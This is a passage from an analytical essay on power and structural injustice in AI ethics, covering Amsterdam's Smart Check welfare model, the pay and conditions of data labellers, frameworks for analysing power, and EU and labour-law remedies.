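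In a trial on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Engineers then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. They did the reverse among applicants who had not deserved it. The gap in wrongful flags between the two nationality groups almost disappeared, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had become less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

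The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, yet was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated how many applications had problems. Raising the cutoff would probably have reduced the number of flags. It is less clear why the bias changed direction.

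In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

#### What the benefit recipients wanted

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project long before there were results. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. The city dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's comments, but the council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone this way was disproportionate. At that rate, about 48 of the 1,600 pilot applications would have been fraudulent, although the model was also meant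 to flag honest mistakes.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefit system and feared another scandal. They may well have been afraid, but their position does not seem unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, an article on a study of benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions, reports that offering a right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly and did not overcome their rejection of AI.

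Members of the council and other advocates also wanted the city to prioritise different problems, including benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in a person's life, and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. His proposal would use much the same technology for the opposite purpose, so he objected to what the city had chosen to look for, not to prediction in general.

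National law limited the city's options. A spokesperson told the journalists that the law creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish people. This supports the structural reading of the case, but it also means critics who wanted Amsterdam to repair the welfare system were asking for something only the national government could do. The city could still have hired more staff to talk to applicants, as a city council member suggested, or searched for people who were missing out on benefits.

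#### Was the failure an argument against technical fixes?

The case is the clearest evidence so far that a good fairness score can keep a doubtful project going. The team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if they couldn't correct the bias. After the reweighting, de Koning said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The Participation Council had already asked the city to stop, for reasons that had little to do with the gap between groups, and equalising the wrongful flags did not address them. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was originally due to start.

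But the fairness test also led Amsterdam to end the project, so it was not purely cosmetic. The city compared the pilot's results with its own standard and stopped when it saw that the model had failed. By contrast, Rotterdam, which had a similar system, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

Bias also remained after Amsterdam ended the pilot, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the Pulitzer Center that returning to the old process was also a decision. The city promised a report on its staff's biases, but it has been postponed several times. Anyone who objects to the algorithm because it judges people unfairly has to object to the old process as well.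 Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, accepted this and said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

Later research has not made technical fixes look much more promising. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), she explains that these methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether it is justified. She adds that there are "a billion ways" to make two numbers equal, and many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting them equal. Weerts still thinks fraud detection could work in some cases if organisations did it properly, but the cost of doing so made her wonder whether it would be better to prevent fraud instead.

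### Data labelling and content moderation

The people who label training data and remove violent posts suffer harms that an audit of a model would not find. In late 2021, workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama began labelling descriptions of murder, torture and child sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train software to detect such text. Journalists later reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour and that the labellers took home about $1.30 to $2 an hour. Sama replied that the $12.50 rate also had to cover overheads and that some workers could earn more.

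The filter that the labellers helped build was a useful technical fix because it made chatbots less likely to show users abusive text. But to build it, the labellers had to read thousands of examples of that text. A more accurate filter would have protected users better without changing the labellers' wages.

Some technical changes help workers. Meta has said that moderators can blur graphic images or view them in black and white. Models can also do some of the labelling, so fewer people see the worst material, but the workers they replace lose that income. Neither change affects hourly pay, quotas or access to counselling, which depend on contracts between large technology companies and their suppliers.

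Workers have therefore turned to the courts. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by moderators in the United States. Two years later Daniel Motaung, a former moderator in Nairobi, sued Meta and Sama in Kenya over working conditions and his dismissal, which he said followed his attempt to organise colleagues. More than 180 other moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases could go ahead. That December, the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports in which a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 of their clients with post-traumatic stress disorder.

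The ruling established only that the claims could be heard, and a diagnosis does not settle who is legally responsible. Companies that specialise in AI training have faced similar disputes. In January 2025 contractors in California sued Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data, alleging that it had made them work with disturbing material without adequate protection.

A defender of the industry could say that these jobs pay more than many others in Nairobi and that campaigns against them leave people unemployed. This is partly true, since Sama's moderators lost their work when the company stopped moderating content after the bad publicity. Young describes a closely similar case, in which the authorities close a clothing factory and others open elsewhere. But these problems are a reason to change what the client pays and requires across all its suppliers, not to leave the conditions as they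 are.

The lawsuits also complicate the critics' account. Unlawful dismissal and unsafe working conditions are ordinary wrongs for which a court can hold a particular employer liable, so calling the whole problem structural would understate some companies' responsibility. But courts can't easily address the low price of the work when every contract is legal.

### What would have counted against the critique

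| Case | Repair | Measured result | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | New versions of three companies' software | Gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men fell from 21–34 points to 2–17 | Police decide whom to search for and how many false matches to accept |
| Health care | Predict illness instead of cost | Black share of selected patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% (estimate) | Lower spending on equally ill Black patients |
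| Amsterdam | Reweighted training data | Gap closed in testing, then reversed in the pilot | Biased caseworkers, low benefits and distrust of claimants |
| Data work | None to the model; lawsuits and settlements | $52 million settlement in the US; Kenyan courts may hear claims against Meta | Low pay set by contracts between clients and suppliers |

The claim that the omissions are largely structural would have failed if the repairs had satisfied the people affected. Hassein's objection was never to the error rate, so recognising Black faces more reliably did not answer it, and the Participation Council did not welcome Smart Check after the reweighting. In health care, the critique would have been wrong if equally ill patients had received equal care once the software predicted illness. Nobody has measured whether they did. This is the most important missing result, because a programme that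 gives people more appointments could plausibly narrow the gap in care.

Organisations that measured bias, saw a gap and went on to examine its causes would be evidence against the claim of harm. The health-care study comes close, since it traced the gap to unequal spending, although its proposed remedy was a new target for the software. *Gender Shades* helped people who wanted to restrict facial recognition. Only the Amsterdam case clearly shows a fairness score helping a project proceed despite objections the score did not answer, and a worse score stopped that project within months. The data workers' case does not test the claim, because it involved no score that could reassure anyone.

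These cases are also famous because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often repairs succeed. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of the systems public bodies actually use. The best counterexample to the critique would be a hospital or welfare office that corrected its software, found that complaints stopped and never attracted a journalist, but hardly anyone has looked for such cases.

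## Ways of analysing power in AI

Amsterdam tested its welfare model carefully for bias, but the city could not determine by comparing error rates whether it should be looking for fraud at all. Several researchers have proposed methods for answering such questions by examining who gains power from an AI system, whose experience counts as evidence, and which institutions and supply chains the system depends on.

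People often call this work the "third wave" of AI ethics, but the phrase has two meanings. Carly Kind, who directed the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, used it in VentureBeat in 2020. She wrote that philosophers had led a first wave of principles and computer scientists a second wave of technical fixes, and that a third wave, about power and justice, had already begun. In 2021 the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe called for a third wave that would deal with AI's environmental harm. Her first wave was about superintelligence and robot uprisings, and her second was about practical problems such as bias and explainability. A typical guideline on privacy and fairness therefore belongs to Kind's first wave but van Wynsberghe's second.

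### Who gains power?

In July 2020 Pratyusha Kalluri, founder of the Radical AI Network, argued in *Nature* that researchers who believe AI is neutral build systems that serve the powerful. Kalluri wanted researchers to ask how AI shifts power, and to create new systems with the communities those systems affect. Anyone can ask this question before a system exists, by listing the people involved and comparing what each can do now with what they could do afterwards. But the answers may be hard to combine, because one system can give a person more power in one respect and less in another.

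*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) defines power over people as the ability to significantly affect their interests, options, beliefs or desires when they cannot do the same in return. This power can vary in degree, scope and concentration. A lender that can remotely disable a borrower's car after a missed payment has a greater degree of power than one that has to send debt collectors. Scope is the share of someone's life that the power covers, and concentration is how many people are subject to the same decision-maker. Lazar's example of concentration is COMPAS. Choosing a fairness metric is an exercise of power, because the chief executive of the company that makes COMPAS could affect thousands of bail decisions across many jurisdictions by preferring one definition of fairness to another.

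In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) applies similar questions to whole societies. In his concluding *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, he tells ethicists to find out who benefits from a technology, who gains power, who is silenced and which business model drives it. He recommends starting with critique, which means tracing how people came to see a technology as natural or inevitable, and whose interests that view serves. He says ethicists should then make judgements, including about how governments should regulate AI.

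One result of this approach is Mühlhoff's concept of "predictive privacy", which concerns what organisations infer about a person from other people's data. It describes a harm that differential privacy does not prevent.

The approach is less helpful for settling disagreements. Mühlhoff writes for sympathetic readers and does not try to win over sceptics. He also recommends seeing AI as a network of people, companies and machines because this view makes criticism easier, not because it is truer than the alternatives. A sceptic could fairly ask how anyone could tell if such an analysis were wrong.

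Mühlhoff is also too dismissive of fairness research, which he describes as a free service to companies that should do the work themselves. But companies' own tests can be misleading. For example, outside auditors measured a much higher error rate for darker-skinned women than IBM's own test had found.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, starts with the people a system harms most. She criticises the idea that a detached observer gains knowledge by reasoning, a tradition she traces through Descartes and Newton. Her alternative, relational ethics, draws on Black feminist thought and on ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa in which people become who they are through their relations with others. On this view, people who have experienced an injustice are usually better placed to recognise it than engineers are.

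Relational ethics also changes what researchers do with a pattern in data. If a model finds more recorded crime in one neighbourhood, they should find out why before anyone uses the pattern to decide where to send the police. Birhane rejects the idea that bias is a departure from one correct description of the world, which engineers could restore by repairing a dataset. *Five views on the foundations of data science* concludes from this that data scientists shouldn't decide alone whether to ignore bias, try to remove it or model the data as they are, because each option reflects values.

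Some of this critique is old. In *Against Relationality*, a response to Birhane, St Johns notes that critics have objected to the West's mechanised and mathematical society for over a century.

The main weakness of relational ethics is that people do not always know what a system has done to them. Black patients could not have known that hospital software underestimated their needs, and only an analysis of the records showed it. Birhane acknowledges that some harms may be invisible to both designers and communities. She also wants researchers to value understanding over prediction, but prediction can help understanding, as in the knee-pain study by Pierson and colleagues, whose predictive model revealed causes that doctors had missed.

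Data feminism makes more use of statistics. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein set it out in a 2020 book of the same name. *Come to us first* (2024) lists its seven principles: examine power, challenge power, elevate emotion and embodiment, rethink binaries and hierarchies, embrace pluralism, consider context, and make labour visible. *Data Feminism for AI* (2024) proposes two more, on environmental impact and consent.

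D'Ignazio and Klein analyse power using the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's "matrix of domination". Researchers who use it examine laws and policies, the officials who enforce them, culture and the media, and everyday encounters. They also look at how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression combine. *The Power Chapter*, from the 2020 book, cites data on childbirth in which Black women with college degrees had more severe complications than white women who had not finished high school. Differences in education therefore could not explain the racial gap, and someone who looked at race and education separately might have missed this.

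Researchers have used data feminism in many settings. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) applied it to Delphi, a model that makes moral judgements, and *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) applied it to workshops in which people label data together. *Come to us first* used it to study AI projects that involve community organisations, and concluded that those organisations should help lead the projects. But data feminism is itself a list of principles, so it has the same problem as the guidelines. Two teams could both claim to "embrace pluralism" and mean different things, and a company could mark all seven principles as met without giving anyone outside it a say.

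### Supply chains and colonial history

Working with the philosopher Larissa Bolte, van Wynsberghe later widened her idea of the third wave. They describe a "structural turn", in which researchers study the systems around a model, including mines, power stations, companies and governments, instead of treating the model as an isolated object. They argue that reforming these systems has to come first and lead to better design, because researchers can't rely on design changes to reform them. They also ask why regulators and the public prefer to look at models in isolation, and who benefits from that preference.

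They illustrate this by comparing AI with electric cars. A car that runs on electricity from coal may pollute as much as a petrol car, so nobody can tell whether it is sustainable by inspecting the car alone. Similarly, engineers can reduce the electricity a model uses for each task, but total consumption may rise if tasks become cheaper and people run more of them. Energy use is much easier to address for a single model than for AI as a whole.

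Structural analysis also considers people whom a test of the model would miss. In *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe point out that debates about AI leave out the miners who extract metals for the hardware and the communities that live beside its electronic waste. However, the further researchers follow a supply chain, the harder it is to say how much of the harm is due to AI, because the same metals go into phones and cars.

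In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) analyse AI through "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlasted colonial rule. They compare today's technology companies to a metropole, the centre of an empire, with users and civil society at the periphery. They look for colonial patterns in automated decisions about people, data labelling, the testing of new systems, national AI policies and international development projects. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

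This approach explains well why companies do certain things in certain places. Mohamed and colleagues discuss "ethics dumping", in which organisations export practices that would be illegal or unacceptable at home. As an example, they say Cambridge Analytica tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there, and planned to use them later in the United States and Britain. The Nigerian election fits this account. But Kenya's election came after the American election and the Brexit referendum of 2016, so it cannot have been a test for either.

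Colonial history is also hard to separate from other causes. Many data labellers live in former colonies, but companies may hire there simply because wages are low and workers know English. Mohamed and colleagues could reply that colonialism helps explain both, and they cite research linking present-day economic inequality to colonial activity. A better test would compare the countries where companies buy labelling with equally poor countries that have a different colonial history.

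Mohamed and colleagues warn that their own categories can reduce people's lives to "the West and the rest", and that scholars may end up speaking for the oppressed. One of their remedies is "reverse tutelage", in which the centre learns from the periphery. As an example, they describe how users exposed faults in Perspective API, a tool that scores toxic language, and how this led to documented improvements. Branford and Kraft were still criticising the tool for its biases in 2026, so the centre's learning was at best incomplete.

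### What the approaches disagree about

The six approaches overlap, and their supporters often cite one another. But they differ on the basic unit of analysis, and therefore on who should act.

| Approach | Basic unit | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Kalluri's question | The relation between those who control a system and those it affects | AI researchers, with affected communities |
| Power-aware ethics | The political order | Voters, regulators, users and ethicists |
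| Structural turn | The model's supply chain and surrounding institutions | Those who can change these systems |
| Relational ethics | Relations between people, starting with those harmed most | Data scientists and affected communities |
| Data feminism | Overlapping forms of oppression | Data teams and community organisations |
| Decolonial approach | Historical relations between centre and periphery | AI researchers, policymakers and grassroots groups |

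These choices lead to different studies of the same problem. A researcher using Birhane's approach to investigate the low pay of data labellers in Nairobi would begin by talking to the labellers. Researchers who followed the supply chain would look at the contract price, and Mühlhoff would probably ask why governments let companies buy labour on these terms. All three studies could be right, but the first would be useful to a union, the second to a company's purchasing department and the third to a parliament.

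The approaches also differ on how far to trust the state. Mühlhoff thinks a democratic state has a mandate to control imbalances of power and that ethicists should support it. Several of the worst cases in *Decolonial AI* involve governments, including New Zealand's use of predictive models in child welfare, which initially targeted Māori families. A law that gave governments more control over AI could reduce the imbalances that concern Mühlhoff but make harms by governments worse.

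Lazar disagrees with Mühlhoff about whether structures have power. For Mühlhoff, structures are patterns of power that emerge from many people's actions. Lazar accepts that structures can give some people power over others, but argues that only agents exercise it. Lazar's view makes it easier to identify who should justify a decision, which McKeown also wanted from her account of structural injustice. Mühlhoff's view is better suited to harms that nobody decided on.

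### Housing inspections in an imaginary city

Suppose a city has 1,000 dangerous rented homes in its northern district and 2,000 in its southern one. Tenants in the north will eventually report 600 of theirs. Tenants in the south, who have less secure leases and fear eviction, will report only 400. The city can carry out 1,000 inspections a year. When it inspected in response to complaints, many of which were minor, it found 250 dangerous homes. It now chooses inspections using a model trained on past complaints that inspectors confirmed, and it finds 500.

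| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous homes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Dangerous homes that tenants will report | 600 | 400 |
| Dangerous homes that the model finds | 300 | 200 |
| Share of reported dangerous homes found | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all dangerous homes found | 30% | 10% |

A routine fairness audit would use the city's records, so it would find the same 50% rate in both districts and the model would pass. A better audit would also send inspectors to 500 randomly chosen homes in each district. If each district has 10,000 rented homes, the inspectors should find about 50 dangerous homes in the north, of which the model would have picked out only about 15, and about 100 in the south, of which it would have picked out only about 10.

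Asking Kalluri's question shows that tenants in both districts have lost the power to summon an inspector. Under the old system, a tenant who complained could expect an inspector to come, but now a complaint only raises the home's score. Even the better audit would miss this loss, because it compares the districts and the loss is the same in both. Some tenants have gained power, however, because the model can prompt an inspection when a tenant is afraid to complain, and the landlord then has no complainant to punish. Kalluri's question does not settle which change matters more, but the city could avoid some of the conflict between them by setting aside some inspections for urgent complaints.

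A team that used Birhane's relational ethics would start with the tenants in the worst homes, who might explain that landlords often raise the rent or evict people after an inspection, and that the city sometimes closes a building without rehousing its tenants. The audit counts every dangerous home the model finds as a success, but a tenant in the position of Young's Sandy might wish the model had not found hers. The city may need to protect tenants from eviction before it sends more inspectors.

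Researchers who follow the structural turn would study what happens after the inspection. Suppose the fine for a dangerous home is much lower than the cost of repairs, so only one landlord in five does the work. Landlords then repair 100 of the 500 dangerous homes that the model finds. A perfect model, which found a dangerous home on every inspection, would raise the number of repairs to 200. A fine high enough to persuade four landlords in five would raise it to 400 with the existing model. Researchers could also examine the model's energy use, but a small model that runs once a year would use very little.

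The city could also use the same data to study landlords or its own enforcement. This would follow Benjamin's proposal for tools that examine how institutions produce risk. *Precision justice* interprets that proposal as a demand to rethink the category of risk.

The audit would still find some problems before interviews did. For example, the model might never select flats above shops because the city's register lists them as business premises. If many of the tenants belong to one ethnic minority, comparing the model's results by ethnic group would quickly reveal a gap. Interviews might never reveal it, because the tenants do not know how the city ranks homes. Interviews could suggest that southern tenants are afraid to complain, but only the random inspections would show that the model finds 10% of dangerous homes in the south and 30% in the north.

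### When is power unjust?

Showing that someone has power is not enough to show that something is wrong, though critics sometimes write as if it were. A city, for example, needs power over landlords to make them repair dangerous wiring. Lazar agrees that power is not necessarily bad, but thinks it always needs a justification, because it can limit people's freedom, place them in unequal relations and take decisions away from the community.

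He argues that power is justified only if it achieves good results, is exercised in the right way and is held by the right people. He calls these the "what", "how" and "who" standards. In the housing example, safer homes would meet the first. To meet the second, the city would have to treat similar cases alike, explain its decisions and let people challenge them. The third would probably require elected councillors, rather than the company that sold the model, to decide which homes take priority.

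The "who" standard can change the verdict on a system that works well. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed a way for phones to warn people that they had been near someone infected. It protected privacy by keeping the data off a central database, which also meant that health authorities couldn't use the data to help their contact tracers. Kind welcomed the design because it stopped dozens of governments from launching invasive apps. Lazar objected to two companies deciding for everyone how to weigh privacy against public health, even if they weighed them correctly. Power had shifted from governments to companies, and one could not tell from Kalluri's question alone whether that was an improvement.

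In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar extends the argument to AI laboratories and asks on what basis they consider themselves democratically authorised to build such disruptive technology. A laboratory could reply that elected governments have the power to stop it and have mostly chosen not to. Such inaction is a form of permission, but a much weaker one than a public decision to go ahead.

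Proper authority does not guarantee justice either, since an elected council could approve a model that harms a minority. Lazar's "what" standard would still rule this out, but people disagree about which outcomes are just. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues against imposing egalitarian accounts of algorithmic bias. It describes a bank that lends less often to a minority whose members have lower incomes because of discrimination elsewhere. Some people would call the bank's algorithm biased, while others would say it accurately predicts who will repay. Critics who think the bank should do more have to explain why, and Mühlhoff leaves much of this unexplained because he chose to write for readers who already share his concerns.

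### Can anyone use these methods?

Another objection is that the analysis never ends. Birhane says that the work "is never done", and researchers could follow the housing model from the inspection department to the rental market, and from there to the mines that supplied materials for its computers. A sensible rule would be to stop when further findings would not change what anyone involved could do. The city can raise its fines and protect tenants, so it should study both, but it doesn't need a history of mining to decide about inspections. Work on fairness metrics does not always have a clear stopping point either, since companies often have no agreed score that is good enough.

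Engineers also complain that these methods rarely tell them what to do. Birhane replies that critical work should not have to offer solutions, because data scientists who expect a solution to every problem tend to discard criticism without one. This is a reasonable defence of research, but it does not help an engineer with a launch next month. The housing analysis does lead to some engineering tasks, such as adding random inspections to the training data and keeping a separate queue for urgent complaints. The larger remedies, including higher fines, are not up to engineers. For those, the methods would be more useful if they specified whom the engineer should tell and who has to respond.

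The lack of testing is a more serious problem. Researchers have applied data feminism to subjects ranging from disaster relief to textile design, but applying a framework does not show that it finds more than another method would. Researchers could give similar teams the same proposed system, ask some to use a fairness toolkit and others to use one of these methods, and compare their predictions with what happened after release. This would not work for every harm. Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe cite the view that many of AI's effects on society are only potential, so nobody can observe them yet. But researchers could count evictions after inspections, and Kasy and Abebe have shown that it is also possible to estimate a decision rule's effect on inequality.

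Companies can also talk about power without giving up any of their own. Birhane gives the example of ubuntu, which is now also the name of a computer operating system. OpenAI's promise to resist concentrated power may be another example. Even sincere supporters can change their language faster than their habits. Kind's institute held an event called "The Ethics Panel to End All Ethics Panels" without a person of colour on the panel, which she later said she regretted.

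People from the industry can be sincere when they talk about power. VentureBeat's *AI ethics is all about power* quotes a warning about "greater concentrations of wealth and power for the elite few" from Fei-Fei Li, formerly chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. She had co-written a Stanford proposal for the US government to spend $120 billion on education, research and entrepreneurship. That money might make researchers less dependent on large companies if it paid for public computing facilities, but it would strengthen those companies if most of it went to them as contracts.

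## Measures that reach beyond the system

Critics who blame structures more than software have proposed measures that only legislatures, courts, public agencies or organised workers can carry out. In June 2025 the AI Now Institute published one of the broadest programmes, *Artificial Power*. It advises campaigners to connect AI to people's economic worries and to support workers who organise. It also calls for a "zero-trust" policy that would ban the worst uses outright, regulate every stage of development and not rely on companies' self-assessments. The institute wants a public plan for innovation that isn't centred on AI. Governments and unions have tried several such measures, with mixed results.

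### Prohibiting some uses

Under a prohibition, an organisation no longer decides whether to use a system. Someone who objects doesn't have to show that the system misjudged her, and the organisation can't defend using it by citing a low error rate. Seven of the 25 human-science articles that Valença and de Souza Santos reviewed support such "ethical refusal", on the grounds that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot become fair.

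The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the best-known attempt. The European Commission's summary, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. Eight of the prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A company that breaks this ban risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

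Some of the prohibitions are narrower than they sound. The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. A tool like COMPAS, which also uses a defendant's criminal record, would probably remain legal, subject to the stricter rules for "high-risk" systems.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI added the ninth prohibition and also postponed those stricter rules. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to *AI Act* (2026), a European Parliament press release from June of that year.

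| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ninth prohibition | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The maker of the hiring model therefore gained 16 months to comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite objection, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and argues that the amendment only postponed those demands. If so, companies still face the same burden, and applicants wait longer for whatever protection the Act brings.

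### Labour rights along the supply chain

Labour law and unions let workers refuse terms that they could not refuse individually, but AI ethics has paid them little attention. In *Politics by Automatic Means?* (2022), Cole, Cant and colleagues searched an academic database for "AI ethics" and got 2,922 results. Only 58 of these were social science publications that discussed the ethics of AI in work and employment. The researchers argue that the debate considers people as citizens and consumers but not as workers, and they have drafted standards for fair work with AI. A company that adopts such standards voluntarily can drop them, so their effect depends on whether workers or regulators can enforce them.

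In May 2023 more than 150 people in Nairobi who had moderated content or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. A union gives them a stronger position than a lawsuit over past conditions, because it can negotiate future pay. But it has little bargaining power if the client can move the work elsewhere, as Young's clothing brands could. Journalists later reported similar complaints from moderators working for another Meta contractor, in Ghana.

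Rules for the companies that buy the work could prevent them from escaping in this way. A 2024 EU directive requires very large companies to look for and address human rights abuses among their suppliers, which could cover data labelling. But in December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to delay the directive until July 2029 and limit it to the largest companies. For companies based in the EU, the threshold is more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover.

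Workers inside the EU have gained more. Under a separate directive on platform work, platforms must explain how their automated systems affect workers, and a human has to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to measure its effects. The directive does not protect workers outside the EU, such as data labellers in Nairobi.

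### Competition law and public computing

In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Tafani argues that companies use the language of ethics to present monopoly power, a problem that calls for law, as a problem for specialists and engineers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, trace the problem to markets that the United States never properly regulated. AI companies depend on these markets for data and cloud computing, and reach their users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead of relying on laws written for other industries.

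Competition law can weaken a dominant company's control over who gets data and customers. In August 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying other companies to make its search engine the default. A year later the judge prohibited exclusive deals for both search and Google's AI assistant, Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February.

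More competition would not help everyone the critics are concerned about. Rejected job applicants don't choose the software that screens them, and data labellers might face more clients competing to cut costs. One executive interviewed for *Owning Ethics* already feared losing out to less scrupulous rivals, and competition without labour or safety rules could make that fear more reasonable.

Public computing capacity would let universities and small companies develop models without depending on a large company. In January 2024 the United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits and Nvidia $30 million in support. The AI Now Institute had warned in 2021 that a resource built on large companies' services could entrench those companies. The EU's AI Factories rely more on publicly funded supercomputers.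 By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites, though the machines still depend heavily on American chips. Public ownership also doesn't determine how the computers are used, so a university could use them to build a better surveillance system.

### Participation that can stop a project

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate decisions in an engineering elite. Ulnicane and Aden (2023), in *Power and politics in framing bias in Artificial Intelligence policy*, propose using concern about overlapping racial and gender bias to open AI governance to more people. But consulting people does not necessarily give them power. Amsterdam's benefit recipients, for example, could object to Smart Check but had no authority to end it.

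German law gives some workers that authority. Since 1972, employers whose staff have elected a works council have needed the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Employers also need the council's consent to guidelines for selecting new staff. A 2021 amendment confirmed that this applies when the employer uses AI to draw up the guidelines, and made it easier for councils to consult an outside expert on AI.

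A German employer might therefore have to persuade its works council before using the hiring model. But the council represents existing staff, whose interests can differ from those of applicants. Staff might like a model that favours people from schools like their own. Fewer than half of German employees have a works council, and a council's rights are limited. In January 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that an employer could let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts without the council's agreement, because the employer couldn't see what they did in those accounts.

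Binding participation is harder to arrange outside the workplace. Staff can elect representatives because they are a known group, but nobody knows who will apply for a job or need welfare next year. A city could give a veto to an existing group, such as Amsterdam's Participation Council, but it would then have to decide whether 15 people can speak for all welfare recipients.

### When a legal duty becomes a test

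Laws can narrow ethical concerns much as guidelines do. Palladino (2023), in *A "biased" emerging governance regime for artificial intelligence?*, describes AI ethics as becoming skewed on the way from principles to practices. The narrowing can start in the principles themselves. Palladino's conference paper *The AI ethical network and its implementation* analysed 61 ethics documents, of which 48 called for preventing bias but only 11 for inclusive benefits.

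The AI Act states its duties in general terms, such as the requirement that high-risk systems have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards that add detail. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it has met the corresponding duty. In most cases the company assesses its own compliance.

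Accuracy is less objective than it sounds. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) show this in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* with the example of an app that detects melanoma, a rare skin cancer. Suppose the app examines 100,000 people, 200 of whom have melanoma. An app that told everyone they were healthy would be 99.8% accurate but miss every case. One that found 180 of the cases but wrongly alarmed 5% of the healthy people would be far more useful, though only 95% accurate.

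The developer has to choose the metrics, decide how to balance them, select representative test data and set a passing score. Each choice affects which patients suffer from the app's mistakes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to prescribe procedures and leave these choices to companies and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to justify their metrics and report accuracy for relevant groups, which is more than many guidelines require. But the maker of a hiring model could do both without anyone asking whether the employer should automate the decision. Only some users, mainly public bodies, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and the EU's AI Office must write a template questionnaire for them.

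*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a proposal for checking systems against the law, clearly narrows fairness when it turns the principle into checks. It says that fairness includes participatory design that reflects society's diversity, but its checks cover gaps in the data, balanced sampling, fairness metrics and, for "inclusive design", whether the system supports assistive technologies. That last check matters to blind users, but it doesn't let anyone take part in the design.

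WACC's *Reframing AI governance through a political economy lens* objects that "responsible AI" ends up as product safety. The AI Act is open to this objection because it is modelled on EU law for products such as lifts and machinery. A lift's safety is much the same in any building, but the effects of the hiring model depend on the local schools.

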